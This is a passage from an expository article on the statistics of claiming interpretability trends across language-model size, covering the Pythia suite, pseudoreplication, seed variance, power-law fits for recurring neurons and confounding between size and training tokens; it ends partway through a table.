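# Statistical standards for claiming an interpretability trend across model scale

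## What a claim about interpretability and model size asserts

Interpretability research studies what the parts of a neural network respond to and how they combine to produce an output. A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable constants, called *parameters*, and training sets those constants so that the outputs fit the data. A model's size is its number of parameters. To find out whether larger models are easier or harder to understand than smaller ones, researchers usually compute an *interpretability score* for several models of different sizes and look for a trend. An interpretability score is any number meant to measure how understandable a model or its parts are, or how strongly some identified internal structure is present.

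The result often reaches readers as a sentence such as "larger models have more interpretable neurons", where a neuron is a single unit of the network that outputs one number. That sentence can mean at least five things:

- These two models differ, and the larger one has the higher score.
- The score rises with size along this model suite, a suite being a set of models of different sizes that one group trained on a common recipe.
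- The score rises with size in most model families.
- Size itself causes the rise.
- Models larger than any tested so far will continue it.

### What each reading adds, and what would refute it

A comparison of two models is a claim about those two trained networks only, so a third model's score has no bearing on it. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, calls such a network a "model instance", meaning one architecture with one set of starting parameters and one training dataset. Two instances of different sizes usually differ in other ways too, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. The claim is false if the two models come out level when they are measured again with a fresh sample of neurons or a new group of human raters.

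A claim that a score rises along a suite of models asserts that the score increases with size across several models. Less obviously, it presumably also asserts that the rise is repeatable, meaning that the score would rise again if the same group retrained every model from new random seeds. Otherwise, the claim would describe only chance results from a few models. Scores at intermediate sizes that fall out of order count against the claim, as do scores that vary as much between repeated training runs as they supposedly rise across the suite.

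A claim about "most model families" no longer depends on one group's data, architecture and habits. Refuting it requires scoring other families in the same way and finding that interpretability stays flat or falls with size in at least half of them. It is hard to decide what to count. Trott points out that nobody has a clear idea of what a representative sample of language models would be, and that the available models mostly exist because somebody had a research or commercial use for them. Ten families from ten laboratories that copy one another's recipes may also amount to fewer than ten independent observations.

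Claiming that size causes the rise adds a different kind of assertion, namely that the score would move if someone changed the parameter count and held the rest of the recipe fixed. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort questions about the inside of a model on a ladder that comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Questions on the lowest rung are about whether A goes together with B, those on the middle rung about whether changing A changes B, and those on the top rung about whether changing A would have changed B in a particular case. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the rung above, because a hidden common cause can produce a correlation as well as a direct effect can. Their examples concern edits to a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally for a given input, but the rule also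 applies to training. Even if the score rose with size in every model family ever trained, that would still be a correlation, since laboratories tend to change several things at once when they build a larger model. If an experiment changes only the parameter count and the score does not move, the causal claim is refuted. If the score also rises when size stays fixed and something else changes, such as the length of training, the original trend becomes much weaker evidence for the claim.

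The last reading concerns models that nobody has measured. A single larger model refutes it if that model's score falls clearly outside the range predicted from the trend. Until someone trains and scores such a model, researchers have to use smaller ones as proxies. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) describes machine learning as traditionally relying on repeated controlled experiments at the target scale. It lists the external validity of proxy models (whether a result from a proxy holds for the target model) among the problems that researchers of very large models now discuss.

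The five readings are not strictly ordered from weakest to strongest. A careful experiment on one model suite can establish that size has a causal effect in that suite without showing whether the same is true of other model families. A forecast based only on correlation can also come true when size has no causal effect, as long as laboratories keep changing everything else in step with size. Once they change the training recipe, the correlation no longer supports the forecast.

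### Parts of a model, and the tools for studying them

A language model processes text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Most language models predict each token from the ones before it, and nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. A transformer's *depth* is its number of layers, and its *width* is how many numbers represent each token as it passes from layer to layer.

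Each layer has two main parts: the *attention heads* and a small network called an MLP, which contains the neurons. For each token, an attention head computes weights over the tokens available to it and brings in information from them in proportion to those weights. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) defines a *neuron* as one coordinate of the intermediate list of numbers inside the MLP. In vision research, the corresponding "unit" is often a whole channel of an image filter, so two studies of single units may have counted different kinds of things.

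A *training run* is one complete training of a model from one random seed. The seed determines the initial parameters and the order of the data, so models of the same size trained from different seeds end up as different networks. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the model saved partway through a run.

Three tools recur in this literature. A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers believe carries out a task, usually because removing it impairs the model's performance on that task. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech. If the probe succeeds, the information can be decoded from the activations, but the model may not use it. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that represents activations as combinations of many "features", only a few of which are active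 at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will have one recognisable meaning. Joshi and colleagues rate the evidence behind such features as associational. The autoencoder finds a sparse description that reconstructs the activations well, but other descriptions might work equally well.

Interpretability scores can measure very different things. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed people images that strongly or weakly activate a unit and asked which of two new images activates it more. The score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 0.5. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron, and an automated procedure scored how well the explanation accounted for the neuron's behaviour. Trott's score, which requires no judge,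 is the average share of attention that a head gives to the immediately preceding token, a pattern he calls 1-back attention. All three scores can legitimately be plotted against model size, but a rise in one would be little evidence about the others.

### The Pythia suite

Much of the evidence on size comes from a single suite of models, Pythia, which the research group EleutherAI built for scientific study. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes choosing consistency between models over the best performance for each. The original suite has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All eight trained on the same text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of English-language data. A second copy of the suite trained on the same collection with near-duplicates removed. Training took 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million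 tokens each. The group saved 154 checkpoints per model: the untrained network, ten early ones at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every thousand steps.

According to the model card for *Pythia-14M-deduped*, EleutherAI later trained this 14-million-parameter model because interpretability researchers asked for a smaller model with the same set-up. With this model and a 31-million-parameter one, the family now has ten sizes.

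| Model | Parameters without embeddings | Layers (depth) | Width | Heads per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 1.2 million | 6 | 128 | 4 |
| 31M | 4.7 million | 6 | 256 | 8 |
| 70M | 18.9 million | 6 | 512 | 8 |
| 160M | 85.1 million | 12 | 768 | 12 |
| 410M | 302 million | 24 | 1,024 | 16 |
| 1.0B | 806 million | 16 | 2,048 | 8 |
| 1.4B | 1.21 billion | 24 | 2,048 | 16 |
| 2.8B | 2.52 billion | 32 | 2,560 | 32 |
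| 6.9B | 6.44 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 32 |
| 12B | 11.3 billion | 36 | 5,120 | 40 |

A causal claim about "size itself" needs to specify how the extra parameters were added, because adding layers and widening them could affect a network's neurons differently. In the table, Pythia gets wider from 14M to 70M parameters but stays at six layers. From 410M to 1.0B, its width doubles and its depth drops from 24 layers to 16.

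The second column matters too, because embeddings, the tables that convert tokens into lists of numbers and back, take up most of the parameters in small models. Without them, the 14M model has just over one million parameters, while the 12B model loses only a few per cent. Biderman and colleagues recommend measuring size without embeddings for most analyses, although the models' names use the total. Which count is used changes the numbers in a trend, as the next part shows.

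The original Pythia suite has one training run on each version of the data for most of its sizes. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds nine runs at each of the five sizes from 14M to 410M, with new seeds for both the initial parameters and the composition of the batches. No comparable set of repeated runs exists above 410M.

### The logarithmic size axis

On a linear axis 12 centimetres long, with one centimetre per billion parameters, five of the eight original Pythia models fall within the first 1.4 centimetres, and the 70M model sits less than a millimetre from zero. Any change between 70 million and one billion parameters, a more than fourteenfold increase in size, is nearly invisible.

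A logarithmic axis gives equal distance to equal ratios, so the step from 100 million to 1 billion parameters takes as much room as the step from 1 billion to 10 billion. This spaces the models fairly evenly, because laboratories tend to choose sizes by multiplication. It also changes how much each model affects a fitted straight line. On the raw axis, the 12B model is so far from the rest that raising its score by 0.10 raises the fitted line at that size by about 0.075. On the logarithmic axis, the same change raises the line by about 0.04. A result that depends heavily on one model is fragile, and the logarithmic axis reduces that dependence without removing it.

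The slope of a line on such an axis is the change in score per tenfold increase in size. In an invented example, a score is 0.50 at 100 million parameters, 0.56 at 1 billion and 0.62 at 10 billion. The slope is 0.06, and doubling the model's size adds about 0.018, because a doubling is about 0.3 of a tenfold step on this axis. Although the line is straight, the returns per parameter diminish steeply. The first gain of 0.06 took 900 million extra parameters and the second took 9 billion.

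The slope of a trend depends on whether a study counts embedding parameters. From 70M to 12B, the total parameter count grows about 170-fold, or 2.2 tenfold steps. Without embeddings, it grows about 600-fold, or 2.8 steps. If a score rises by 0.20 over that range, the slope is 0.09 per tenfold increase in total parameters and 0.07 per tenfold increase in non-embedding parameters. Slopes from two papers are therefore hard to compare if the papers don't specify which count they used.

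Trott measured 1-back attention, the share of a head's attention that goes to the preceding token, in nine runs each of the 14M, 70M, 160M and 410M models. He took the highest value that any head reached at any checkpoint in each run, and regressed these maxima on the logarithm of model size. The estimated slope was 0.07, with a standard error of 0.01. If the logarithm is base ten, as in another regression in the paper, this maximum rises by about seven percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. The 410M model is 29 times as large as the 14M model, or about 1.5 powers of ten, so the total rise would be roughly ten points.

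### A simple trend model

All of this fits in one line:

y = a + b·log10(size) + error

Here y is the interpretability score of one model, b is the slope per tenfold increase in model size, and a sets the height of the line. (a is the line's value for a model with one parameter, so it has no useful interpretation on its own.) In the invented example, b is 0.06 and a is 0.02. The error is the difference between a model's actual score and the line. If a second 1-billion-parameter model scores 0.59 where the line gives 0.56, its error is 0.03, about as large as the effect of tripling its size.

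The five readings can be written in terms of y, a and b. A difference between two models is a difference between two values of y. A rise along a suite means b is above zero for that recipe, and a rise in most families means b is above zero for most recipes. On the causal reading, b is the change that would follow from altering size alone. Extrapolating means assuming that the same a and b hold at sizes outside the data.

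If larger models in the sample also trained for longer relative to their size, or at a different learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters), then b is confounded. It measures the combined effect of everything that changed, and estimating it more precisely will not separate the parts. Extrapolating from b is also risky, because a line that fits well between 70 million and 12 billion parameters may not fit at 100 billion.

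With too few models, or too few runs of each, the error term is unknown. A line fitted to two models passes exactly through both scores, so the fit shows no error, even though each score could have been different with another seed or another sample of neurons. The same problem affects claims that size makes no difference, because an estimate of b near zero is informative only if the error is small enough to rule out slopes that would matter.

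The line may also fit well but describe something other than interpretability because of problems with the score, y. A score that counts only what passes a fixed threshold can jump when the underlying quantity changes smoothly. The value a score takes by chance can change with model size. For example, if a score is based on the best head in the model, that head is chosen from 24 in Pythia 14M and 1,440 in Pythia 12B. Some scores also mean different things in different architectures.

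Experimenters in other fields have names for these distinctions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which deals with trials that give some people access to an AI system, separates four kinds of validity. Construct validity concerns whether the measurement captures what it is supposed to capture, which is the question about y. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment caused the difference, which corresponds to b. Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether there is an effect, how large it is and how certain, which depends on the error term. External validity concerns where else the finding holds. According to the guidelines, a measurement that is valid in one condition may not be equivalent in another, and researchers have to test for that. This applies directly to trends across model size, so a score that works well on a 70-million-parameter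 model has to be tested again at 12 billion.

Published trends differ. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that interpretability improves with training compute in models they built around labelled concepts, while OpenAI found that its automated explanations worked poorly for larger models. Zimmermann and colleagues found no gain with size across nine vision models. Dravid and colleagues found that neurons that recur across models become more selective with size, while the other neurons do not.

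## How many sizes and training runs a trend needs

A claim that interpretability changes with size is a claim about trained models, so the evidence for it depends on how many models researchers have trained and scored. This is easy to forget because each model contains so many things to measure. Suppose someone scores 10,000 neurons from 0 to 1 in each of three models of different sizes. Within each model, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, which is roughly how far a typical neuron lies from the model's average. The standard error of each average (its likely error from sampling only some of the neurons) is 0.3/√10,000, or 0.003. If two of the averages differ by 0.05, that difference is about twelve times its standard error and will be statistically significant in an ordinary test.

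Such a test rules out only the chance effects of which neurons were sampled. If the same group trained the smaller model again from a new seed, the copy's average might also differ from the original's by 0.05. The test would then return an equally tiny p-value, although both networks have the same number of parameters. All the neurons in a network share the same starting weights and data order, so anything peculiar about that training run can shift them together. Ten thousand neurons from each of three models therefore provide only three observations about size. Treating them as thousands of observations is called *pseudoreplication*. Similarly, a botanist who gives three trees different doses of fertiliser and measures ten thousand leaves on each has only three observations about dose.

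Prompts, human raters and checkpoints can all raise the same problem as neurons. Scoring a model on a million prompts, or at all of its 154 checkpoints, measures that model very precisely but doesn't increase the number of models.

### What a few sizes can show

The order of the scores gives some evidence of a trend, even without a fitted line. If scores are unrelated to model size, all k! orderings of k models are equally likely. The chance that scores rise with size at every step is therefore 1/k!, which is 1/6 for three sizes and 1/120 for five.

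That holds if the researcher predicted a rise before looking. If they would also have reported a steady fall, the chance doubles, to 1/3 for three sizes. Trying several scores also makes a lucky ordering more likely. With ten independent scores that are unrelated to size, the chance that at least one rises in perfect order is 84% across three models and 8% across five.

A fitted slope uses the distances between scores as well as their order. Its 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus a multiple of the standard error. The multiple depends on the *degrees of freedom*, which is the number of observations minus the number of fitted parameters. A straight line has two parameters, its height and its slope. The multiple is close to 2 with hundreds of models but 12.7 with three, because only one degree of freedom is left to estimate the noise.

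| Model sizes | Chance of the predicted order | Multiple for a 95% interval | Chance that pure noise gives R² of 0.99 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 6 | 12.7 | 6% |
| 4 | 1 in 24 | 4.3 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 1 in 120 | 3.2 | 0.04% |
| 6 | 1 in 720 | 2.8 | 0.004% |

The last column concerns R², the share of the variation in the scores that the line accounts for. Papers often quote it as a sign of a good fit, and three points can produce a very good fit by accident. If the three scores are independent random draws from a normal distribution, and the sizes are evenly spaced, R² reaches 0.99 about 6% of the time and 0.9 about 20% of the time. (With more points a high R² is much harder to get from noise, although it still does not establish that the relationship is a power law.)

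Adding a fourth size shortens the interval more than any later addition, because the multiple falls by two-thirds. After six sizes the gains are small, with the multiple falling to 2.4 at eight sizes and 2.3 at ten.

### Where the error in a slope comes from

The trend model of the previous section had a single error term. Splitting it in three makes it possible to see which kind of extra work would help:

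y = a + b·x + s + u + e

Here x is the base-ten logarithm of model size, and y is the score of one *item*, such as a neuron, in one training run. All runs of a given size share the same deviation from the line, s. For example, Pythia 1.0B has 16 layers while the next smaller model has 24, and retraining it from another seed would not change that. The deviation u is specific to a single training run and comes from its seed, and e is specific to a single item. The standard deviations of s, u and e are σsize, σrun and σitem.

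Suppose that there are r runs at each size and m items in each run. Averaging all the scores at one size leaves s untouched, because every run shares it. It divides the variance of u by r and the variance of e by r·m, so the average for one size has variance

V = σ²size + σ²run/r + σ²item/(r·m)

The usual least-squares slope is a weighted sum of these averages, in which each size has the weight (x − x̄)/Σ(x − x̄)² and x̄ is the mean of the x values. The variance of a sum of independent terms is the sum of their variances, each multiplied by its squared weight. The squared weights add up to 1/Σ(x − x̄)², which gives

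Var(b) = (σ²size + σ²run/r + σ²item/(r·m)) / Σ(x − x̄)²

Suppose, for example, that a study uses five model sizes spaced evenly on a log scale from 100 million to 10 billion parameters. Measured in factors of ten above the smallest model, the x values are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, so Σ(x − x̄)² is 2.5. If the three standard deviations are 0.03, 0.04 and 0.3, and there is one run per size with 1,000 neurons per run, the numerator is 0.03² + 0.04² + 0.3²/1,000 = 0.00259. Dividing by 2.5 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.032.

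Scoring 100,000 neurons per model instead of 1,000 almost removes the third term, but the standard error stays near 0.032 because that term was already tiny. With these values, about 60 neurons per model are enough to bring the neuron-sampling variance below the variance between runs. Training five runs at each size lowers the standard error to about 0.022. An unlimited number of runs would only lower it to 0.019, because averaging over runs does not remove a deviation that they all share.

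The earlier invented example had a slope of 0.06 per tenfold increase in size. With five sizes and one run of each, the 95% interval would be 0.06 ± 0.10, which includes both zero and a slope more than twice as steep. An analyst who pooled the 5,000 neurons and ignored which models they came from would calculate a standard error of 0.006 and report 0.06 ± 0.012. With three sizes over the same range, the correct interval would be 0.06 ± 0.46, which is too wide to be useful for a score that runs from 0 to 1.

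The same formula can be used to decide how to allocate a fixed number of training runs. Ten runs could cover five sizes twice, for an interval of ± 0.084, or ten sizes once, for ± 0.058. The second design is better for estimating the slope because each new size averages out size-specific deviations as well as seed variation, and adds a degree of freedom. But with only one run per size, those two kinds of error can't be separated. If one model falls off the trend, nobody will know whether another seed would have brought it closer. Widening the range of sizes also helps. Five single runs spread over three orders of magnitude give a standard error of 0.021, about as good as training every model five times over the narrower range.

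The formula assumes that errors are independent and have the same spread at every size. Neurons in the same layer are probably not independent, so 1,000 of them probably provide less information than 1,000 independent neurons would. An error common to all the models, such as one caused by unusually generous raters, doesn't change the slope if it shifts every score by the same amount.

### What repeated training runs have shown

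Replacing the invented value of σrun with a real one requires repeated training. Van der Wal and colleagues trained the smaller Pythia models 45 more times, bringing the total to ten runs at each of the five sizes up to 410M. They define stability as the standard deviation of a measurement across seeds.

On the multiple-choice tests where the models beat guessing, larger models consistently scored higher, and runs of the same size mostly ended with similar scores. Their answers to individual questions varied more. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, settled at about 0.5 between each run and a reference run of the same size. Two runs can therefore reach similar accuracy while getting different questions right, so a small spread between runs on one score doesn't guarantee a small spread on another. Anyone proposing a new interpretability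 score would have to measure its spread separately.

van der Wal and colleagues also trained probes for seven linguistic properties, among them parts of speech, named entities and sentiment. Probe scores rose with size, and the pattern held across seeds. With fifty trained models behind it, this is an unusually well-supported trend in an interpretability score, at least within one suite and up to 410M. A second measure from the same probes, which concerns how compactly they can encode a property, gave a more mixed result. For syntactic properties it ended at similar values at all sizes, while for semantic ones the models above 100 million parameters did better.

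The probe scores' trajectories through training have an average correlation of 0.99 between model sizes, with a p-value below 0.001. Each correlation is computed over combinations of task and checkpoint, and almost any two scores that start low and rise during training will correlate strongly. The correlation is good evidence that the curves have similar shapes, but the p-value is harder to interpret because successive checkpoints of one run are not independent observations.

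In two of the ten runs at 410M, the training loss (the error in predicting the next token) spiked and test performance dropped suddenly. The rule that identified these two runs as outliers found none among the forty runs at smaller sizes. A group that trained one model per size could easily have drawn one of the two at the end of the size range, where a single score has the most influence on the slope. For the five sizes from 14M to 410M, a score that is 0.10 too low at 410M lowers the fitted slope by 0.057 per tenfold increase in size, which would nearly cancel the invented slope of 0.06.

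The two outliers alone are weak evidence that larger models train less reliably, since two outliers scattered at random among fifty runs would fall in the same size group 18% of the time. Another sign comes from van der Wal and colleagues, who used a statistical model to sort each run's checkpoints into five states according to properties of the parameters, such as their overall magnitude. The step at which runs left the first state varied by 700 steps or less at each of the four smaller sizes, but by about 22,600 steps at 410M, even without the two outliers. The assumption of equal spread may therefore fail, and researchers who measure σrun on small models and apply it to large ones may be underestimating the error at large sizes, where it matters most.

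Trott drew on these runs to study 1-back attention, using nine at each of four sizes, or 36 in total. He tested each run at 16 checkpoints on ten English stories. At every size, strong 1-back attention appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens. The heads behaved very consistently from story to story, so more text would have added little.

These heads varied much more in where they formed. In the 14M model, for example, the strongest ones tended to appear in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. A mean over seeds describes such a split poorly. A single run per size would have been enough to show roughly when 1-back attention emerges, but could have been misleading about where.

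Larger models developed 1-back attention earlier, increased it faster during training and reached a higher maximum. Trott regressed each of these three measurements on the logarithm of model size. His regressions included a term for the seed but none for deviations shared by all runs of one size, which assumes that σsize is zero. If it isn't, the 36 runs provide less information about size than 36 independent observations would, and the cautious approach is to treat them as four observations, one per size. According to the table above, an estimate from four sizes has to be at least 4.3 times its standard error for the interval to exclude zero.

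The rise in the maximum passes easily, with an estimate of 0.07 and a standard error of 0.01, a ratio of 7. The other two findings do not pass. The earlier onset has an estimate of −0.18 and a standard error of 0.05, a ratio of 3.6, and the faster increase has an estimate of 0.01 and a standard error of 0.003, a ratio of 3.3. This check is rough because it uses standard errors from a different analysis and the published figures are rounded. Still, it suggests that the finding about the maximum is the most secure of the three, and that a fifth size would help more with the other two than further seeds would. The 31M model is an obvious candidate for the fifth size because it also has repeated runs.

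Pairs of models can be pseudoreplicates too. To find out what makes two runs develop alike, Trott correlated the trajectories of every pair of runs and regressed the correlations on the sizes of the two models and whether they matched. Thirty-six runs make 630 pairs, but each run appears in 35 of them, so one odd run affects 35 data points. An ordinary regression treats all 630 as independent, so its standard errors of 0.002 are presumably too small. The average correlations, 0.99 for runs of the same size and 0.95 for runs of different sizes, are still informative.

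### A power law for neurons that recur across models

Dravid and colleagues make the most ambitious recent claim of this kind. They report that the number of Rosetta Neurons, their term for neurons that respond to the same inputs in separately trained models, follows a power law in model size. They measure size by the average number of neurons in the models being compared, where most studies would use the number of parameters.

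To match two language models, they run both on the same ten million or so tokens of text. They first average each neuron's activations over stretches of text whose boundaries both models share, because different models divide text into tokens differently. They then compute the correlation between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other. Two neurons match if each correlates better with the other than with any other neuron in the other's model. This condition, *mutual nearest neighbours*, excludes one-sided matches, in which a neuron's best match correlates better with a different neuron.

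One pair of models of about the same size gives one point. Repeating the procedure with larger pairs from the same two families gives a curve, to which they fit

number of matches = c·xᵅ

as a straight line after taking logarithms of both sides. The exponent α came out between about 0.5 and 0.7, with R² around 0.99, for language models from roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters. Vision models from 80 million to 5 billion parameters gave a similar range. At these exponents, a model with ten times as many neurons has between three and five times as many recurring ones, so their share of all neurons falls by half or more.

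Two controls test whether larger networks produce more matches only because they offer more candidates. Dravid and colleagues applied the procedure to untrained networks with random weights, using three seeds, and found few matches and no systematic increase with size. They also shuffled the input positions for one model in each pair of trained networks, which keeps each neuron's distribution of activations but destroys the correspondence between the two models. Only about 20 to 100 matches remained, again without the trend. A further check used a looser matching rule that accepts any pair in which each neuron is among the other's k best matches. This raised the counts but left the exponents well below 1.

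These are good controls for the matching procedure. They provide no information about how much the counts would change if someone trained the models again, because nearly every point rests on one published run of each model. Nor are there many points. The language results consist of five curves with between three and six points each. For a straight-line fit, R² and the number of points k determine the relative size of the standard error:

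standard error of α = α·√((1 − R²) / (R²·(k − 2)))

The table applies this to an exponent of 0.6 and an R² of exactly 0.99.

| Families in the comparison | Points | 95% interval for an exponent of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, OPT | 6 | 0.52 to 0.68 |
| OPT, Qwen2.5 | 5 | 0.49 to 0.71 |
| Pythia, OPT, Qwen2.5 | 4 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| Pythia, GPT-2 | 3 | −0.17 to 1.37 |
| Pythia, OPT, GPT-2 | 3 | −0.17 to 1.37 |

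A three-point curve with an R² of 0.99 is compatible with no growth and with growth faster than the number of neurons. The longer curves rule out both no growth and growth proportional to the number of neurons.

The five curves share models and neurons, so they are not five independent confirmations. They draw on 21 models in total, and Pythia 1.4B and OPT-1.3B each appear in four of the five. The three-family curves also count only the neurons that the pairwise comparisons have in common, so their counts are subsets of counts in the other curves. The exponents would therefore tend to agree even if another set of families had given a different value. In the two longest pairwise vision curves, the three smallest points use one family of image-generating models, and the two largest use two others.

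In these families, the number of recurring neurons almost certainly rises with model size. The total number of neurons grows about fiftyfold from the smallest language model to the largest, so an exponent of 0.5 to 0.7 implies a seven- to fifteenfold rise in recurring neurons. Differences between seeds would have to be enormous to reverse that. The evidence that recurring neurons make up a shrinking share of the total is nearly as strong, since the exponent is below 1 for every curve with four or more points.

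The exponent itself is much less certain. Across the range from 0.5 to 0.7, a hundredfold increase in neurons would give between ten and 25 times as many matches. The exponent also depends on measuring size in neurons. Parameters grow about 300-fold over the range in which neurons grow fiftyfold, so the same curves would have exponents of roughly 0.35 to 0.5 if size were measured in parameters.

Dravid and colleagues offer a theory of why growth should be slower than linear. They assume that a network represents more features than it has neurons, and that the importance of the feature at rank r declines as r to the power −β, with β above 1. A network with N neurons has a budget proportional to N for giving features clean, dedicated neurons, and each feature brings diminishing returns. Under the best division of that budget, the number of cleanly isolated features grows as N to the power 1/β.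 Any exponent below 1 fits this account for some value of β, and the observed ones imply a β between about 1.4 and 2. An independent measurement of β would make the theory a test of the exponent. Until then it supports only the direction. (Their simulations of the theory use eight network sizes with ten runs at each setting, a far better design than anyone can afford with trained language models.)

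The same models provide the evidence that recurring neurons become more selective with size. For language models, the selectivity score is the *excess kurtosis* of the similarities between the direction in which a neuron pushes the output and the direction of each token in the vocabulary. This statistic is high when a few values are extreme and the rest are close to zero, so a neuron that strongly promotes a handful of tokens scores high. In Pythia, the mean score for recurring neurons rises with size, while the mean for the others falls slightly and stays near zero. OPT and Qwen2.5 show the same general pattern.

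For vision models, Dravid and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge whether the 20 images that most activate a neuron have a single visual feature in common. They tested five separate groups of 100 recurring neurons at each model size, along with matching groups of other neurons. The proportion with a single feature rose with size among recurring neurons and fell among the others. Five groups of neurons from one network show how much the result depends on the choice of neurons, but not how much it depends on the training run. The agreement between three language-model families and a vision-model family is better evidence, although the procedure identifies Pythia's recurring neurons by matching them with OPT's, so those two families are not independent.

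Some of the missing information would be easy to collect. The two smallest Pythia models on the six-point curve, 160M and 410M, each have ten training runs. Matching each run with the corresponding OPT model would show directly how much the counts vary with the seed.

### What an interval around a slope covers

A comparison of two model sizes is at the opposite extreme from a power law. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) changed either the direction or the length of the vectors that represent tokens in the middle layers of Pythia 410M. They rotated or rescaled each vector by amounts that moved it the same distance, then measured how much the model's loss increased. At a distance of 2, rotation increased the loss 23.2 times as much as rescaling. In Pythia 1.4B the ratio was 56.8.

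Vardhan and Teja suggest that larger models may rely more on direction, but they caution that this observation rests on two sizes from one family. They are right to be cautious, because a line through two points leaves no degrees of freedom to estimate a confidence interval for the slope, and a score unrelated to size would be higher in the larger model half the time. The ratio was also higher in the larger model at distances of 5 and 10, but these measurements come from the same two networks. Their experiments also use five random seeds and produce very small p-values, but the seeds select the directions of rotation, so the p-values test the difference between rotating and rescaling within a model.

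Results from other families make a trend with size look less likely. OPT-1.3B, nearly as large as Pythia 1.4B, had a ratio of 32.7 at the same distance, which falls between the two Pythia values. In TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, the effect reversed, and rescaling did about five times as much damage as rotation. Models of about the same size therefore differed more than the two Pythia models of different sizes did.

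The rise may also have a simpler explanation. In the 410M model, the ratio falls quickly as the distance grows, from 42.9 at a distance of 1 to 23.2 at 2 and 5.4 at 5. The 1.4B model's ratios of 24.4 at 5 and 6.0 at 10 are close to the smaller model's at 2 and 5. If vectors in the larger model are two to two and a half times as long, a given distance is a proportionally smaller disturbance, and the two models might respond almost identically to disturbances of the same relative size. Measuring distance as a fraction of vector length would settle this without training more models.

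Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, reports a trend over six Pythia sizes. The score is based on the models' outputs. It measures the distance between the words a model uses to continue a text and the words people choose, after a separate program has converted both to vectors that represent meaning. This distance fell as the logarithm of model size increased, with a slope of −0.00872 (95% interval −0.01202 to −0.00556). The data came from 640 positions in five stories and 64,000 human responses, and the result replicated a similar decline that Picozzi had found on other texts.

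The interval comes from a *bootstrap*, which draws many new datasets at random from the original, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the slope varies across them. It captures only the variation in whatever is redrawn. Picozzi redrew human participants, sentences within each story, and the texts that the models generated, and states that the interval is conditional on the five stories. The six trained models stayed the same in every draw, so the interval covers σitem in the variance formula but leaves out σsize and σrun.

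It is therefore a good estimate of how much the slope would change if other people had read other sentences from these stories and the same six models had continued them. It does not cover the effect of retraining the models, which the scatter of the six values around the line partly captures because it reflects every source of error. With six sizes from 70M to 2.8B, as in the earlier comparison, the ordinary regression interval excludes zero only if the standard deviation of that scatter is less than about 30% of the total fall from the smallest model to the largest. Repeated runs at 70M, 160M and 410M could also give a direct estimate of the variation between seeds for half of the sizes.

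## Separating model size from training tokens and learning rate

Adding model sizes and training runs makes the estimated slope more precise, but it can't remove *confounding*, where something else that affects the score changes along with size. If hospitals gave a new drug only to their younger patients, a better recovery rate could come from the drug or from the patients' youth, and treating another thousand patients the same way wouldn't show which.

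Model size is confounded with tokens per parameter even in a suite as carefully controlled as Pythia. Biderman and colleagues trained every model on about 300 billion tokens, to match the earlier GPT-3 and OPT suites, so the smaller models were trained on far more tokens per parameter than the larger ones.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | 4,260 | 0.0010 |
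| 160M | 1,850 | 0.0006 |
| 410M | 740 | 0.0003 |
| 1.0B | 296 | 0.0003 |
| 1.4B | 212 | 0.0002 |
| 2.8B | 108 | 0.00016 |
| 6.9B | 44 | 0.00012 |
| 12B | 25 | 0.00012 |

From the smallest model in this suite to the largest, size rises about 170-fold and tokens per parameter fall by the same factor. The learning rate also falls, so size is confounded with both.

### What an equal token budget rules out

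All the Pythia models read the same text in the same order, so the 12B model's score can't be due to having read more text than the 70M model. Researchers often infer from this that a trend across Pythia can't be a training effect, but the inference fails if the score depends on how many tokens a model trained on relative to its size.

Adding training tokens to the trend model makes the problem visible:

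y = a + b·log10(size) + c·log10(tokens) + error

Here b is the effect of a tenfold increase in size with tokens fixed, and c is the effect of a tenfold increase in tokens with size fixed. Since tokens equal size multiplied by tokens per parameter, the same equation can also be written as

y = a + (b + c)·log10(size) + c·log10(tokens per parameter) + error

Suppose that a score does not depend on size once tokens per parameter are fixed, and that it falls by 0.06 for each tenfold increase in tokens per parameter, perhaps because long training packs more meanings into each neuron. Then c is −0.06, and since b + c is zero, b is 0.06. Across the finished Pythia models, the score would rise by 0.06 for each tenfold increase in size, or by about 0.13 over the whole suite. In a suite with constant tokens per parameter, the score would not change with size.

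A group that trained a larger model on the same text would correctly find that the score rises, and a group that also increased the text in proportion to model size would correctly find that it does not. Using the Pythia slope to predict the second group's result would therefore be a mistake. That mistake could not be detected from the finished Pythia models alone, because the logarithms of their size and of their tokens per parameter have a correlation of exactly −1.

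### Ways of matching models

Every comparison between sizes holds something equal, and each choice gives a different slope.

| Held equal | Slope with size | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | b | What changes if a group trains a larger model on the same text? |
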